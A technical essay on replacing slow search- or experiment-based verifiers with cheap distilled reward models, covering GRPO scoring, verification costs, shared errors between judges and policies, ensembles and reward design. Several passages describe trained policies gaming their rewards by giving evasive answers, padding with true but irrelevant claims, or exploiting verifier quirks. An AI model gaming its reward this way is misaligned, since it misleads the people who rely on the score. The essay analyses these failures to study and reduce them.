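# Distilling expensive tool-grounded verifiers into cheap learned reward models

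## How verifiers that search or simulate work, and what each verdict costs

A tool-grounded verifier is a program that checks a language model's output against something outside any model's weights, such as a search engine, a document index, a simulator or a real experiment. Developers use these verifiers to measure how often a model's statements are accurate or its designs work. They can also use the verdicts as a training signal, but training requires far more verdicts than measurement does, and verdicts that require a web search or a simulation are slow and expensive to produce. Developers can instead collect a limited number of verdicts and train a cheap model to predict the rest. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The model that produces the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the distilled model. Here, the teacher is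 a whole procedure that includes the search engine or the laboratory.

Developers wanted outside evidence because a judge that resembles the model under training (the policy) may share its mistakes. If both are language models trained on much the same text, they can learn the same error, and the judge will then accept it in the policy's output. A search result or a measured test score comes from neither model, so there is less reason to expect the verifier to make the same errors as the policy.

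### Rewards, rollouts and group-relative scores

In reinforcement learning, the developer samples outputs, called rollouts, from the policy. A reward function scores each rollout, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable.

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward with a simple rule, such as comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running generated code against tests. Where no rule exists, developers usually train a reward model, a separate neural network that scores an output given its prompt. Neither method works well for long factual answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that no exact procedure can verify several paragraphs of prose, and that a language model acting as judge is unreliable here because it also hallucinates.

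Much current work turns rewards into weight updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Some older methods train an extra network, the critic, to estimate how good an output for a given prompt ought to be. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the others. If rollout i has reward r_i, its advantage is

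A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. Implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator because the standard deviation is zero when all rewards in a group are equal. Every advantage in such a group is also zero, so the policy learns nothing from it.

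Suppose a verifier checks four rollouts that answer the same question and finds that 90%, 70%, 70% and 50% of their claims are correct. The mean score is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The right-hand half of the table shows the same group if the verifier's only mistake is to score rollout D at 0.9.

| Rollout | True reward | Advantage | Reward with one mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
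| A | 0.9 | +1.41 | 0.9 | +1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | −1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | −1 |
| D | 0.5 | −1.41 | 0.9 | +1 |

Training now encourages the worst answer as much as the best. It also discourages B and C, which were neutral before, because the group mean has risen, even though their own rewards were correct. A verifier's mistake on one rollout therefore affects the others in the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to prompts with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. In a group of sixteen with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a single "right" verdict gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group is right. If that single verdict is an accepted error, meaning a wrong output that the reward scores as right, the optimizer most strongly reinforces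 a wrong output. Chen and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

GRPO also raises the number of verdicts that training needs, since a comparison within a group takes several rollouts for every prompt.

### Checking one answer by search

VeriScore is a search-based verifier for long answers. Song, Kim and Iyyer designed it as an evaluation metric in *VERISCORE* (2024), and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the primary measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. VeriScore works in four steps.

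The first step is extraction. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence for context, and writes out the claims. A claim is one checkable factual statement that makes sense on its own, with pronouns replaced by names, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California." The extractor skips advice, opinion, fiction and figurative comparisons, such as one between a plant pigment and a superhero's cape.

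The program then uses the text of each claim as a Google query and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. It does not open the pages.

In the third step, a language model compares the claim with its search results and labels it supported or unsupported. Every part of the claim needs support, so a claim that describes the right event but gives the wrong date is labeled unsupported.

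The last step averages the verdicts on an answer's claims. If 17 of 23 claims have support, the answer's factual precision is 17/23, or 0.74. Precision alone would give a perfect score to an answer that states only one safe fact, so VeriScore takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims in answers of that type. With K = 20, recall is 0.85 and the final score is 0.79.

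A claim labeled "unsupported" is usually one that the search snippets neither confirmed nor contradicted. Song and colleagues first had annotators sort 320 claims into supported (55%), contradicted (under 3%) and inconclusive (about 42%), then merged the last two groups into "unsupported". For example, the claim that Japanese people met tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era was labeled unsupported because no snippet mentioned the period and the stuffed tigers together. A model trained on such labels learns what search snippets tend to confirm, which overlaps with what is true but can differ from it, especially for long claims about causes or significance.

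Retrieval-based verifiers can perform badly in specialist fields. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested this kind of pipeline on 540 open-ended medical answers in which clinicians had marked the errors. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier and a strong retriever over 30 million medical passages, the pipeline refuted only 17% of the errors. Counting "no evidence" and "ambiguous" as error verdicts raised the share to 45%, but caused so many false alarms that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was below 6%. On a smaller subset that clinicians had double-checked, the pipeline caught 26% of the errors when only refutations counted and 56% when the other two verdicts counted as well. The same pipeline reached F1 scores above 70% on two benchmarks of ready-made scientific and COVID-19 claims. Part of the reason is that a medical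 corpus may hold no passage that settles a claim a language model has made up. Whoever distils a verifier should check its labels on the intended subject before paying for thousands of them.

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, measured the load of a search-based verifier before building a single-pass replacement. A typical answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, so checking it takes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 model calls to judge the claims. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds.

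Rajendhran and colleagues report that retrieval takes 21.4 seconds per answer and language model calls take 83.0 seconds. Retrieval, which supplies the outside evidence, is therefore about a fifth of the total. The rest goes to the model calls that split up the answer and read the search results. Using a cheaper model to read the results can save money and cut most of the delay while keeping the search.

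Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 answers by prompting commercial models at 2024 prices, or about $2.60 per answer. They also fine-tuned smaller open models to extract and judge the claims. These avoided the commercial models' fee but took about four hours on one GPU to extract the claims from 400 answers, and about two more hours to judge every 10,000 claims.

### Checking one proposal by experiment

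Other verifiers run experiments. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to judge proposed changes to machine-learning programs. One recorded case concerns the activation function of an image classifier, the small nonlinear function applied between the network's layers. The existing program uses a standard choice, ReLU, and scores 0.5997. A language model proposes a replacement in words: a smoother curve with three learnable parameters. A second model call turns the proposal into code, and may rewrite only the part of the program that defines the function. The system then trains three different networks on three image datasets with the new function, measures their test accuracy and compares the combined score with the old one. The verdict is improve, tie or lose. When Bai and colleagues train a policy to write such proposals, an improvement earns a reward of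 +1 and anything else earns −1.

No language model interprets the evidence in that last comparison, so a persuasive description cannot win a better score. But the verdict covers only one run of one implementation of the idea. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had two models each implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Most of the other eight ideas either were open-ended, leaving real choices to the implementer, or had a run that failed in one version. In their main dataset they ran each idea once, and they acknowledge that part of any measured change may be training noise.

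Running time varies widely with the size of the experiment. Bansal and colleagues worked with small prediction tasks and stopped every run at 15 minutes. In one task, averaging a simple text classifier with a second model cut the log loss (a measure of prediction error) from 0.432 to 0.361. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 704.7 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, to run its 140 machine-learning research tasks, or about five hours per task. Its 30-task subset, MLS-Bench-Lite, needs 99.2 hours, or 3.3 per task.

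### The arithmetic of one training step

Bai and colleagues use 256 rollouts in each training step, with 16 proposals for each of 16 starting programs. The table applies that number to the verifiers above. The entries for 64 at a time assume four equal rounds with no delays between them.

| Verifier | One verdict | 256 in sequence | 64 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore, original version | 100 seconds | 7.1 hours | 6.7 minutes |
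| VeriScore, parallel version of Chen and colleagues | 5 seconds | 21 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Small experiment at its 15-minute limit | 15 minutes | 64 hours | 1 hour |
| Average MLS-Bench-Lite task on one H100 | 3.3 hours | 35 days | 13 hours |

For the verifier in the second row, Chen and colleagues cut the average time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. They send all the sentences of an answer to the extractor in one batch, run the searches concurrently and batch the judgements. The verifier needed 32 H100s, alongside 32 for training and 8 for generating rollouts. That was 44% of the GPUs, and it ran a model of 70 billion parameters to judge a policy of 8 billion. They sampled only four rollouts per prompt. The 20 seconds in the table is probably optimistic, since verifying 64 answers at once could need several such clusters.

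Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce their number. At the typical load, one step of 256 answers needs 5,888 searches and 9,472 model calls. The step would cost about $660 at Song and colleagues' 2024 cost per answer. A run of 1,000 steps would send nearly six million queries to the search engine.

Whether the verifier is the bottleneck depends on how long the rest of the training step takes. Let N be the number of rollouts, t the time for one verdict and W the number of verdicts that can run at once. Verification then takes roughly N × t / W, and never less than t. Let T be the time for generating the rollouts and updating the weights. If the system can check finished rollouts while it generates others, the verifier becomes the bottleneck once N × t / W exceeds T. Otherwise, all of the verification time is added to the step.

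If T is two minutes, the original VeriScore would have to check about 213 answers at once to keep up. No number of machines is enough for the 15-minute experiment, because a single verdict takes longer than the rest of the step. The developer can then let the GPUs sit idle, train on rewards that arrive several steps late and apply to an older version of the policy, or run fewer experiments.

### Paying for verdicts once

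Distillation amortizes the cost of a verifier, meaning that a one-time cost is spread over many later uses. We collect n verdicts from the teacher, train a distilled model on them, and use that model to score later rollouts. If each teacher verdict costs c, scoring N rollouts without distillation costs N × c. With distillation, it costs n × c for the labels, plus the cost of training the distilled model, plus N × d, where d is the cost of one prediction.

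Bai and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 real verifications, and a policy that tested every proposal by experiment reached it in about 40 steps. Collecting the same number of VeriScore verdicts as labels, at 100 seconds each, would take 278 hours of verifier time. If training lasts 1,000 steps, or 256,000 rollouts, scoring every rollout with VeriScore would take about 7,100 hours. A distilled model that needs one second per answer would score them in 71 hours. Including the 278 hours for labels, that is about a twentieth of the time VeriScore would need. Training the distilled model would add to this, but perhaps not much, since Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on VeriScore's outputs in one to two days on four GPUs.

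With these numbers, distillation yields a net saving only after about 40 steps, so a developer who plans a shorter run does better to call the verifier directly. Reusing the labels for a second policy or a repeated run increases the saving, because the verifier doesn't have to produce them again.

All of this assumes that the distilled model's prediction is worth as much as the teacher's verdict, which is doubtful. The teacher labelled outputs from a particular set of models and prompts, and the policy moves away from that set with every update. Also, if the distilled model receives no search results or measurements, it judges from its own weights, which makes it the kind of judge that outside evidence was supposed to replace.

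## What independence from the policy means, and how much of it can survive distillation

Independence from the policy can mean three things, and a verifier may be independent in one sense but not the others. In each case, the verifier accepts or rejects a claim that is either true or false.

A verifier has extra information if it can consult a source containing relevant facts that are not in the policy's weights. One example is a parish register that records a person's date of birth, provided the policy's training data did not include a copy.

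A verifier has separate errors if it is no more likely to accept the false claims that the policy tends to make than to accept other false claims:

P(accept | false, policy makes the claim) = P(accept | false)

Suppose the policy and the verifier are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 1% of questions, but if their errors coincide, both are wrong on the same 10% and the verifier catches none of the policy's errors.

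A verifier resists steering if the policy cannot raise its score without getting more of the answer right. This matters during training, when the policy changes its outputs in response to the score. For example, a verifier might accept any claim followed by a citation, real or invented. If the policy initially writes no citations, the flaw does no harm at first, but after some training it may account for most of the errors the verifier accepts.

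A program that checks formal proofs uses only the axioms and the proof, so it has no extra information, yet it rejects an invalid proof however the policy words it. A search engine can supply extra information and still share the policy's errors if a popular myth is common in both the search results and the training data.

### How far a search-based teacher has these properties

A search-based teacher's main strength is access to information the policy lacks. It can find pages that appeared after the policy's training, or facts too rare in the training data for the policy to retain.

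Its errors are only partly separate from those of other models, because a language model still reads the search results. That step is close to a standard task called natural language inference: given a passage, decide whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 such problems, each with labels from 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

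n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, whereas fewer than one such problem would be expected from independent judges.

These figures probably overstate the trouble for a claim checker. The individual judges were wrong on roughly 30% of the problems, many of which also divided the human annotators. About half of the errors that all nine judges made came from overusing the label "contradiction". VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims, so confusing the two doesn't affect its score.

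Shared reading errors are also not necessarily the policy's errors. A policy gets a date wrong because of information stored in its weights, while the teacher's reader may accept the date because it misread a snippet. The two errors are most likely to coincide when the snippets don't settle the question and the reader relies on its own memory. Kohli's result is most discouraging for developers who hope to correct the teacher's misreadings by having more models read the same snippets.

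Resistance to steering is weaker still, because the policy chooses which claims to make, even though it cannot edit web pages. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a summarizer with reward models that read the source document and scored whether the summary followed from it. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Access to the source did not prevent this, because a vague summary can still be accurate. VeriScore's recall term penalizes answers with too few claims, but a policy can replace a risky claim with a safe one without changing the number of claims.

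### What the best distilled model outputs

Let V be the teacher's verdict on rollout y to prompt x, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The distilled model sees x and y but no search results, and outputs a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1. Anything else it can use is in its weights, w. Define

m(x, y) = P(V = 1 | x, y, w)

The quantity m is the probability that the teacher accepts a claim, given all the information available to the distilled model. Equivalently, it is the share of claims the teacher accepts among those the model cannot tell apart.

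Developers usually train such a model with squared loss, (V − f)², or log loss, −V log f − (1 − V) log(1 − f). Both have their lowest expected value at f = m. For squared loss, write V − f as (V − m) + (m − f) and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero, because x, y and w determine m − f, while V − m averages to zero by the definition of m. What remains is

E[(V − f)²] = E[m(1 − m)] + E[(m − f)²]

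The term m(1 − m) is the variance of a verdict that equals 1 with probability m. It is irreducible because it does not depend on f. The term (m − f)² is estimation error, the squared distance between the trained model and the best possible one, which better training can reduce. With log loss, setting the derivative −m/f + (1 − m)/(1 − f) to zero again gives f = m, and the irreducible part is the entropy of the verdict.

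If m is 0.3 for a whole class of claims, the best distilled model has a squared error of 0.21 on them, the same as a program that always outputs 0.3.

The distilled model is trained to predict the teacher's verdict, which can differ from the truth. Suppose the teacher accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and a claim has a 25% chance of being true given the information available to the distilled model. Then the probability that the teacher accepts the claim is m = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The teacher's random errors average out over many labels, so a distilled model can be steadier than its teacher. Systematic errors do not average out, so if the teacher regularly accepts a popular myth, the distilled model learns to accept it too.

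The output f depends only on the input and the weights, and the weights come from pretraining, the teacher's labels and random numbers. Any information f carries about whether a new claim is true must therefore come from the input, the pretraining data or the labels. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that calculating with data cannot add information about anything outside it.

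A distilled reward model can sometimes judge a claim from its input alone. A rollout may state that a woman was born in 1890 and graduated in 1885, or the prompt may include the document that settles the question. Pretraining also supplies well-known facts, but a model that is cheap to run is usually small, and small models retain fewer rare facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models about facts from little-read web pages, with no search allowed. The strongest models failed outright on 2–3% of the questions, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters failed on 41–81%. A small distilled model may therefore hold less of the relevant information than the policy it scores.

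### Facts to look up and results to work out

The derivation assumed that the distilled model can work out whatever x, y and w imply. Real networks do a limited amount of computation on each input, so a model can also fail when it has all the information it needs.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of each kind of failure in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open language model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, and no amount of reasoning would have produced the right one. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct count can be worked out from the question, and DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells out its reasoning, found the one D by going through the word letter by letter.

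Kalai and colleagues call birthdays arbitrary facts, meaning that no pattern links one answer to the next. They analyse a classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell valid statements from errors, which is close to what a closed-book distilled model has to do. Such a classifier can do little better than guess on arbitrary facts missing from its training data. They also estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in a pretraining corpus appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. That bound assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right, and further training can change this. In the earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as arithmetic, where they see no statistical reason for a pretrained model to make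 things up.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes the difference. In the classical theory, an encrypted message that an unlimited computer could crack contains all the information in the original, even though a real reader gets nothing from it. The paper instead measures information by how well a restricted family of predictors can do. By that measure, computation such as decryption can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the same idea to physics, where what a learner can extract from data depends on its computing limits as well as the data.

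For distillation, it matters which error term the difficulty falls into. A birth year missing from the model's training data adds to the irreducible term, m(1 − m), which further training on other people's birth years does not change. If a simulation's input determines its result, then with unlimited computation m would be 0 or 1 for every input and the irreducible term would vanish, so all of the distilled model's error is estimation error. Each label is also an example of a rule that covers other inputs, so the verdict on one bridge design can help predict the verdict on another.

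Something learnable in principle may still be impossible to learn in practice. An encrypted message and its key fully determine the decrypted text, but recovering that text without the key is hard by design. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of computational hardness as a separate cause of error.

The input must also determine the result. The machine-learning experiments of Bai and colleagues depend on the code and datasets as well as the written proposal, so a distilled model that reads only the proposal lacks information about how a second model will implement it. Even with the code as input, the distilled model can't predict the random variation between training runs. Laboratory measurements often pose two problems, because the outcome depends on a long calculation and on details of the sample that nobody recorded.

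### Eight birth years

Suppose we ask the policy when an obscure engraver was born. It produces eight rollouts with eight different years, one of them correct. The teacher finds the engraver in a museum catalogue and gives the correct rollout a reward of 1 and the others 0. With group-relative scoring, the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so training moves the policy towards the right year.

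A closed-book distilled model has no record of the engraver. If the teacher accepted 30% of similar claims in the labelled data, the model gives every rollout a reward of 0.3. Because the rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

The model gives all eight rollouts a score of 0.3, even though they give eight different years and at most one can be right. It scores each rollout separately, and 0.3 is an average that includes prompts on which the policy repeats one correct year. If the model could compare the rollouts, their disagreement would lower the scores, but it would lower them all equally, so the advantages would still be zero.

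In practice, the scores would differ slightly. Suppose four rollouts get 0.29 and four get 0.31 because the model scores typical-looking years slightly higher. The standard deviation is 0.01, and dividing by it produces advantages of −1 and +1. Training then pushes the policy towards typical-looking years as strongly as if the scores were far apart. Chen and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing, which would leave advantages of only ±0.01.

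Now suppose two of the wrong rollouts avoid the question. One states only that the engraver made prints, and the other names the capital of France. The closed-book model scores them 0.6 and 0.95, respectively. The teacher finds support for both statements and gives each a 1.

| Rollout | Teacher's reward | Advantage | Closed-book reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct year | 1 | +1.29 | 0.3 | −0.53 |
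| Wrong year (five rollouts, each) | 0 | −0.77 | 0.3 | −0.53 |
| Year omitted | 1 | +1.29 | 0.6 | +0.81 |
| Famous fact instead | 1 | +1.29 | 0.95 | +2.38 |

The policy can steer the teacher here as well, because the teacher rewards an evasive answer as much as a correct one. But the teacher still reinforces the correct year, while the closed-book reward discourages it as strongly as the wrong ones. If a developer added a penalty for failing to answer the question, the correct rollout would get the highest reward from the teacher. With the closed-book model, the penalty would stop the evasions, but the correct and wrong years would still be tied at 0.3.

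If the policy is only guessing, leaving out the year is reasonable to learn. But the closed-book reward gives the same incentive to a policy that has the right year in its weights, because the score depends on which facts the distilled model has stored. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a small distilled model will often lack facts that a larger policy has.

### What the labels can pass on

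One objection is that the labels came from outside. Every verdict reflects a search or a measurement, and training stores some of that information in the distilled model's weights. More labels therefore change w, and with it m, as well as reducing the estimation error.

Labels can pass on information about a new rollout in at least two ways. In one, the distilled model memorizes a verdict and applies it when the same claim comes up again, which is useful if training returns to the same prompts. The number of labels limits how much the model can learn this way. Ten thousand accept-or-reject verdicts carry at most 10,000 bits, or about 8,800 if 30% of them are acceptances. Identifying one birth year among 100 equally likely ones takes 6.6 bits, so even with perfect memory, the model could learn only about 1,300 birth years from 8,800 bits.

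The distilled model can also learn patterns in the policy's mistakes, and these patterns do extend to new claims. For example, the policy may usually get a person's workplace right but exact dates wrong, or it may tend to invent co-authors. The labels reveal these habits, which the policy's weights may not represent as errors. A distilled model that has learned them can rank two rollouts about an unfamiliar person if only one contains a co-author who looks invented, but it still cannot choose between two equally plausible years.

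Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, offer evidence that labels carry knowledge from one model to another. They trained language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from smaller models of 1 to 3 billion, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%.

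To see where the gain came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the large models on the correct answers. On test questions where the small labeller was right and this comparison model was wrong, the student trained on the labeller's output was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute that entirely to knowledge passed on by the labels. This probably overstates the labels' effect, since two training runs of one model rarely fail on exactly the same questions. However, gains were larger on tasks where labeller and student made less similar errors, which fits their explanation. A labeller with a search engine differs from the student more than another language model does, so its labels may pass on more knowledge.

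In the same study, the student learned what only the labeller got right on the training examples about as well as it kept what only the comparison model got right. On new examples, however, it more often reverted to the answers it would have given before training.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found something similar in reward models. They trained two open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2, on the same human preference data with the same settings. They then had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about freedom and achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and words about love and relationships lower. With 77,000 comparisons in the training data, the gap narrowed early in training and then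 stayed open. Offsetting it took around 100,000 comparisons, and even then a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen differed from the other two.

One-word answers about values differ from factual claims, and the preference data may have contained little about such questions. That lack of coverage makes the case relevant to distillation, where the starting weights determine the scores of claims the labels don't cover. A budget of 10,000 verdicts will leave many claims uncovered.

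### Errors that models share

The choice of starting weights therefore matters. The policy's own base model is tempting because the developer already has it. In the birth-year example, a distilled model built from those weights would probably not score all years equally. If pretraining left the policy leaning towards 1874, the distilled model may lean the same way and so reward the mistake the policy is most likely to make. The labels can teach it to lower its scores for obscure birth years in general, but they don't supply the correct year.

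Choosing a different base model helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and sharing an architecture added about 8, so most of the overlap was also present between unrelated models. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after controlling for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

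Some of this overlap reflects questions that mislead everyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Surprising events add to every forecaster's error, so the 0.77 partly reflects surprise rather than flaws the models share. But surprise is a weaker explanation for the gap between models and humans, because it affects human forecasters too.

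Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers without a reference solution. It marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, scores rose with the similarity between the judge and the judged model, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

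In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models as both solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks. They measured verifier gain, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier. Gains were smallest when a model checked itself, larger when it checked another model in its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Training a model to reason made it more likely to accept its own wrong answers but better at checking models from other families.

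These results favour using a different model family for the distilled model than for the policy. But Lu and colleagues found the clearest benefits in mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it. On tests of factual recall, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it. Using a different family may remove a shared bias towards 1874, and the engraver's scores would then return to a flat 0.3.

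Cheap specialized judges also seem to share errors with language-model judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two decision models, which are cheaper and faster than language-model judges. The two came from different vendors and had different underlying networks, but their errors still coincided with those of the language-model judges. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training data, overly literal reading, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference labels. Its data cannot separate these causes, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the reference label was doubtful.

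### What averaging several models removes

A developer might train several distilled models and average their scores, or treat disagreement between them as a warning. Eisenstein and colleagues tested averaging on reward models. They pretrained T5, a small language model, five times from scratch with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times. They then used the reward models to pick the best of several summaries. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat the original policy's output 85.3% of the time. Averaging over five fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging over five pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Varying the pretraining seed helped more, but pretraining is the more expensive step, and few developers can repeat it.

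Some failures persisted in every version. In a task on helpful answers, about 8% of the human-rated responses contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. The shorter summaries with fewer numbers, described earlier, also appeared whichever ensemble member or average supplied the reward.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why with a short calculation. Write judge j's error on a response as c + u_j, where c is common to all judges and u_j is particular to one. If these parts are unrelated to each other, then for J judges

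variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Adding judges shrinks the individual part of their error but not the common part. Disagreement depends only on the individual part, so judges that share a serious error can agree perfectly.

The same holds for several models distilled from one teacher. Averaging their scores removes some of the estimation error and moves the result closer to m, but it does not reduce m(1 − m), because none of the models has the missing fact. Five such models may all give each of the engraver's eight birth years a score of 0.3, so comparing their scores would not reveal the problem. The models also share any systematic errors in the teacher's labels.

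In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four judges was worth only about 1.5 independent judges, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.56. They also show that if a developer picks the highest-scoring of K responses, the score overstates the true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the judges' average score. This bound ignores any constant offset and assumes that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. For K = 16, it is 2.35 times the standard deviation of a single judge's error with one judge, 1.92 times with four, and 1.76 times with infinitely many at the same correlation. Reinforcement learning can exceed the bound, which does not account for the policy continuing to adapt to the reward.

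No analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If the responses are mediocre and every judge overrates them by the same amount, the scores can be identical to those that accurate judges would give good responses. Only a measurement from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

A single stronger judge is a poor choice for that measurement, because noise in its scores looks like an error that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. The developer calculates each judge's error against both measures and takes the covariance between the two sets of results, which cancels the noise. They suggest measures that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate learned judge. In their tests, two learned judges proved unreliable, with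 a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The tool-grounded teacher can serve as one of the measures, but if it is search-based, a language model reads what it retrieves, and the method would miss any misreadings that model shares with the ensemble.

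## Cutting the cost while still consulting outside evidence

A distilled model that receives no search results cannot check facts that are missing from its weights. Before accepting that limitation, a developer can try to make the search-based verifier itself cheaper to run. The verifier finds text, reads it and turns the readings into a score, and each of these steps can be made cheaper.

The searches cost little, and most of the expense comes from the model calls. Rajendhran and colleagues put the price of search at $0.75 per thousand queries, so the 23 searches for a typical answer cost less than two cents. The nearly six million queries in a run of 1,000 steps would cost about $4,400.

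### Running the full pipeline in parallel

The most conservative option is to change only the scheduling. The parallel version of VeriScore that Chen and colleagues used still runs a new search for every claim in every rollout, so the reward keeps whatever independence VeriScore has, but it requires a second cluster of GPUs.

Chen and colleagues trained for only one pass through about 4,000 prompts with four rollouts each, which required roughly 16,000 verdicts. Even checking the answers one at a time, at five seconds each, would take about 22 hours. Collecting 10,000 verdicts to train a distilled model would require more than half as much verification.

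Factual precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, averaged over six benchmarks. Both figures come from VeriScore, though it ran on different underlying models from those used in training, and no human checked the answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model adapting to VeriScore's quirks, a risk Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

An accurate verifier can still make a poor reward. Chen and colleagues give a badly formatted answer −1 and score every other answer as

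R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The last term is meant to keep answers relevant.

Precision needs the relevance term because the policy could otherwise raise the first term by adding true but irrelevant claims. For an answer with 17 supported claims out of 23, the first term is 17/24, or 0.71. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises it to 27/34, or 0.79, although all six unsupported claims are still there. Chen and colleagues saw this happen in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the policy said that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

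With μ = 0.1, padding that makes an answer lose the comparison lowers its reward by 0.1, slightly more than the 0.086 the padding added. But if λ is also 0.1, the ten extra claims add another 0.044 for detail, so padding again raises the total reward. The results fit this arithmetic. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
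|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward that produced the highest precision also produced the answers GPT-4o rated lowest, so a developer who tracked only the verifier's score would have picked that reward.

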